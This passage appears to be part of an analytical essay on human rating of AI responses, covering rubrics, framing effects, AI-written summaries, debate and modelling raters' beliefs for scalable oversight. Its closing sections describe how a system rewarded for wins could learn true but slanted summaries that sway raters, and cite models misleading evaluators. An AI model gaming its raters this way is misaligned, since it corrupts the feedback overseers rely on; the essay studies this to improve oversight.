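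The result is less decisive than it looks, because the better responses were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which response was longer. Under some assumptions, they estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers' success rate would be roughly 56%, not far above the rubric's 54.2%. They point out that length may be part of quality, since careful legal work often covers more exceptions. But a lawyer who picked the longer response without reading it properly would also do well on the original test.

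The experiment also didn't test the conflict between A and B, in which A is more complete but less decisive. The instructions that set the quality levels raised or lowered six qualities together, including completeness and willingness to take a position, so an excellent response was supposed to be both more complete and more decisive than an intermediate one. The lawyers' success at ranking those responses is little evidence of how they would judge A against B.

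The rubric's content clearly matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced people judged 100 pairs of responses with human-written rubrics and with AI-generated ones. Their choices matched the dataset's labels for the better response 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics but only 61.0% with the generated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Since the same two people used both kinds of rubric, the generated rubrics probably led them to worse verdicts.

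### Showing both descriptions, or asking twice

A developer can apply the rule of judging by the fullest description by showing the rater both descriptions of A. The rater then can't choose A merely because she overlooked the missing answer, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much each feature counts.

Having raters settle on a description before they judge may work better than asking them to think harder. In a 2003 paper, the psychologists Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir reported that people who enjoy effortful thinking were about as susceptible to framing effects as others when each person saw only one version of a problem. When people saw both versions, those who enjoy effortful thinking gave more consistent answers. This makes sense if these people want to be consistent but don't usually come up with the other description themselves.

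Consistency is an imperfect test, though, because a rater may just be repeating her first judgment. Showing both descriptions on one page avoids this, although she still has to read one of them first. It also doesn't help a rater who hasn't settled how to weigh coverage against giving an answer.

Asking for one verdict per description suits that rater better because she doesn't need an overall preference. She can say that A is the better survey and B is the better answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for a similar reason. In their lottery example, comparing outcomes teaches a system that winning is better than losing, while comparing decisions teaches it that buying a ticket was a bad idea. A system trained on only one kind of comparison would miss what the other teaches.

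Someone still has to combine the verdicts, but developers could reduce the guesswork by also asking raters for an overall verdict. If the rater who scores A at 2 and −1 prefers B overall, then coverage must count for less than a third of the total. Another pair, in which the missing answer matters less or the coverage is better, would narrow the range further. Yang and colleagues make the related suggestion that a rubric could inform a direct comparison instead of replacing it, but they didn't test this.

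### May the developer just choose?

A developer could reply that she never wanted to know what raters care about. On the view Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who are entitled to decide what to measure. If a medical company wants responses that always mention dangerous drug interactions, it can tell raters to check for them, whether or not the raters find such responses pleasant. A rater who would have preferred another response isn't misrepresented, because the company didn't ask for her preference.

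This is a strong reply, partly because refusing to stipulate isn't neutral either. As Kirk and colleagues point out, not defining "helpful" leaves the decision to the raters, often a small group of American crowdworkers who don't represent the model's users. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see the developer's choice and object to it. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of the prescriptive approach, but warn that whoever writes the guidelines may ignore minority views.

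But the developer's right to choose what to measure doesn't let her call it whatever she likes. If she told raters to judge A and B only as surveys, she has learned which one covers more, so she can't report that people find A more helpful. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset or model disclose the questions the raters answered. Later users of the data could then see that a high score for "helpfulness" measured coverage.

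A developer who sets the criterion can also fail by her own standard. For example, she may want responses that help users decide well, but tell raters to judge coverage because it's easy to check. Her raters may then agree almost perfectly while the model learns to give long surveys to people who need a quick answer. In the legal experiment, experts wrote the rubrics and other experts reviewed them, yet the rubrics barely separated the better responses from the worse ones. A developer can likewise misdescribe her own aim, and high agreement among her raters could make the mistake harder to notice.

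The developer's best option is probably to stipulate how raters should treat different users, rather than one description for every response. The guidelines could tell raters to judge a response by what the user says they need, such as a quick recommendation or a thorough survey. When a user asks only whether to leave their job, the developer can have the model ask which they want. If the model has to answer immediately, the developer must decide how much a missing recommendation counts, and the raters' agreement with that decision is no evidence that it was right.

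## What happens when an AI system supplies the description?

Guidelines only help a rater who knows what is in the responses. Response A takes a minute to read, but AI systems also write research reports and programs that a rater may lack the time or expertise to check. Developers can give the rater AI-written help, such as a summary of the response, a critique of its faults or an argument for a particular verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents model-written critiques as one way to help raters, but warns that someone who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

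### One line above a long response

Suppose A is 3,000 words long and the rating page shows a one-line summary above it. Both "Sets out the financial and career reasons for staying and for leaving" and "Does not say whether the user should leave her job" would be accurate summaries.

The rater discussed earlier preferred A when she knew only that it sets out both sides, but preferred B once she had read all of A. If she reads only the first summary, she will pick A, but she would change her mind after reading the full response, even though the summary is entirely true. After reading the second summary, she will pick B.

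She could protect herself by asking why the first summary doesn't include a recommendation. A good summary normally would, so the omission is some evidence that A doesn't make one. But she can reason like this only if she trusts the system to include whatever matters most.

Reading A would also correct her mistake, though it would take the time the summary was meant to save. But if she has no settled way of weighing coverage against an answer, the summary may still determine which of them she has in mind when she chooses.

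### How summaries change people's choices

Summaries by language models often have a different slant from their source. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that the summary's sentiment differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested. They also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original review. This is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of roughly 60%, though the university calls it "32% more likely". The researchers had chosen examples where the slant changed drastically, so a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect.

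A summary can change a text's slant without containing anything false. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), includes a long review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer likes the apps and the wallpaper, finds the tablet light and attractive, and still enjoys it most of the time. She also complains about the storage, the battery and the speakers, and is sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the apps and the customization but gives most of its space to the faults and the return. Every point in it comes from the review. Another language model classified the review's slant as neutral and the summary's as negative.

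They count this as a distortion, but one could also say that the summary captures the reviewer's main point, since she writes that she is disappointed and is returning the tablet. "Lists many things she likes" and "rejects the product" are both accurate descriptions of her review. We would need to know how much each description counts before we could say which slant the summary should have had.

The direction of the change also varies, so developers can't correct for slant by subtracting a fixed amount. In the earlier version of the paper, summaries of Amazon reviews most often made positive reviews neutral. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings.

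In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. People who read about benefits had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms had attitudes less favourable by about the same amount. Only the summaries about harms significantly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

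The questions in these experiments, such as whether to buy a particular headset or how favourably to view a debated practice, had no correct answers. The results therefore bear more directly on indeterminacy than results on factual questions would, because we can't just say that one group got it right. But each person saw only one version, and a summary can give people new information or leave some out. Someone who would have bought the headset after reading the summary may have had a firm preference about headsets but a poor idea of what this one was like.

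### When there is a correct answer

With factual questions, researchers can check whether help improves raters' verdicts or only changes them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, each of which high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI system that searched the web matched 87.7% of these labels, while ordinary raters working alone matched 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, it matched only 60.5% of the labels, while the raters' majority verdict matched 71.3%.

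The researchers then gave nine groups of raters different kinds of help from this system and compared them with a group that had no help. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing raters search results and quotations from relevant web pages raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the system's verdict was right and did no significant harm when the verdict was wrong. Other groups also saw the system's reasoning and verdict. They were 86% accurate when the system was right, but significantly less accurate than raters without help when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than raters without help.

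When the researchers tested the raters again after the raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate. Critiques have also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

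These results suggest showing raters passages from a response instead of the AI system's verdict on it. For response A, that would at least stop raters from copying the verdict. But the system would still have to select the passages. It could quote the paragraph that compares the pension with the shares, or a closing line such as "Only you can decide." When raters judge whether a sentence is true or false, a misleading selection of quotations lowers their accuracy, and researchers can detect the drop. With A and B, researchers could see that the raters' verdicts had changed, but not whether they had become worse.

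Jain and colleagues think people will still be needed as AI systems improve, partly because humans are "definitionally more accurate" about human preferences. This is plausible if it means that a preference must be held by humans to count as a human preference. But a rater who would choose A after reading one accurate summary and B after reading another may have no preference between A and B that she could accurately report.

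### Two systems that argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help people judge systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a human judge decides which won. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge could recognize a flaw once someone pointed it out, even if she would never have found it herself.

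Suppose one system argues for A and the other for B. If the first tells the rater that A sets out both sides, the second can win support by telling her that A doesn't answer the question. The rater is therefore more likely to hear both descriptions than if one system had written a summary.

The first system's description is true, so the second system can't refute it and can only offer another true one. After the debate, the rater has something close to the fullest admissible description of A, but that description still doesn't determine how much weight to give each feature.

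Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate by showing one group two full outputs from the AI system, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This group did no better or worse than people without help, whether the system's own verdict was right or wrong, and the researchers suspect that some participants may have ignored the arguments. The test was weak because neither side could reply to the other. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In the job example, the debaters no longer have that advantage once the rater knows that A sets out both sides and makes no recommendation.

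A defender of debate could reply that seeing both descriptions is often all a judge needs. Many people would quickly form an overall preference once told that A is thorough but gives no answer. The debaters can also help by arguing about how much each description should count. One might point out that the user asked a direct question, and the other that she mentioned no deadline and is making a decision that will affect her for years. These are good reasons, and they could reasonably change a rater's mind.

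This is probably right for many raters, and developers can check it by reversing the order, as in the test proposed earlier, or by having other systems make the arguments. If a rater sides with whichever argument came last, developers can tell which system won the debate, but they still don't know which response she prefers.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers could also let raters judge with incomplete information and correct for that afterwards. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator thinks the AI system did. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball could treat their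 approval as approval of holding it.

In the model, people evaluate behaviour by its features. Let λ be how strongly a feature is present, ε how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R how much she likes it. Then, adding over all the features,

actual value = Σ λR, and the evaluator's score = Σ εR.

If developers know λ and ε, they can work out R from her scores on enough different examples, and then calculate the actual value of everything the system does.

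For example, suppose a rater reads only summaries, takes them to be complete and scores B at 0. She scores A at 2 because its summary mentions only its coverage, and another response at −3 because its summary mentions only that the response doesn't answer the question. The developer can infer that coverage is worth 2 to her and a missing answer −3. Since A has both features, its actual value to her is 2 − 3 = −1, so the developer can rank A below B even though she scored it above B.

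This doesn't work if some feature never enters the evaluator's beliefs. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, someone reviewing code misses a security flaw in one piece. If she believes none of the code has such a flaw, her scores are consistent with any value of R for flaws, even a positive one. A system trained on the wrong value could learn to write insecure code. The problem disappears if she also scores a piece of code in which she notices the flaw.

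Now suppose the rater has read A and knows that it has both features. Her beliefs are accurate, so ε equals λ and no correction is needed. If she scores A at 2 after reading one summary and at −1 after reading the other, the same sum would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible for any R because the model assumes that R stays fixed. Lang and Forré accept that people may not have full access to their own R, but they assume that each person has one.

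Someone could adapt the model by letting ε stand for how much attention the rater pays to each feature. The first summary would then give coverage a strength of 1 and the missing answer 0, and the second would do the reverse. This makes coverage worth 2 and the missing answer −1, so A is worth 1 and beats B. But the calculation assumes that both features deserve full attention. With the earlier weights of 0.25 for coverage and 0.75 for an answer, A loses, and the rater's beliefs about A don't determine which weights are right.

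### A reward for the winning description

Lang and Forré warn that when evaluators can't fully understand what an AI system does, training may reward behaviour they believe is good over behaviour that is actually good. They cite experiments in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overestimating the models' performance. When a response has two accurate descriptions, a system can gain approval without misleading anyone about the facts.

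Suppose a system writes both response A and its summary. A rater values response B at 0, and values A at 2 after reading one accurate summary but at −1 after reading another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater picks A 88% of the time after the first summary and 27% of the time after the second. If the system earns a reward each time A wins, training will push it towards the first summary, although A hasn't changed. For a rater who dislikes long surveys, the most successful summary might be "Leaves the decision to the user", which is also true.

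All of these summaries would pass a fact-check, and raters may not notice their effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 people on AI summaries of Amazon reviews. The summaries changed people's opinions of the products, negative ones more than positive ones, but people often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

The incentive could affect the responses as well as the summaries. If a survey is easier to describe attractively than a recommendation, the system can get more reward by writing surveys, even for users who need an answer by noon.

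Developers could have a separate system write the summaries, and reward it when a rater reaches the same verdict from the summary alone as she does after reading the whole response. This would discourage misleading omissions. But if her verdict after a full reading depends on which feature she is thinking about, there is no stable verdict for the summary to match. In a debate, an opposing system would supply the description that the first system left out, but it too is rewarded for winning, so both systems may learn to make their own descriptions more vivid. Developers could instead require every summary to state, in random order, how well the response covers the considerations and whether it answers the question. The system that benefits from the verdict would then no longer choose the description, but the developers would have to decide which features every summary must include.
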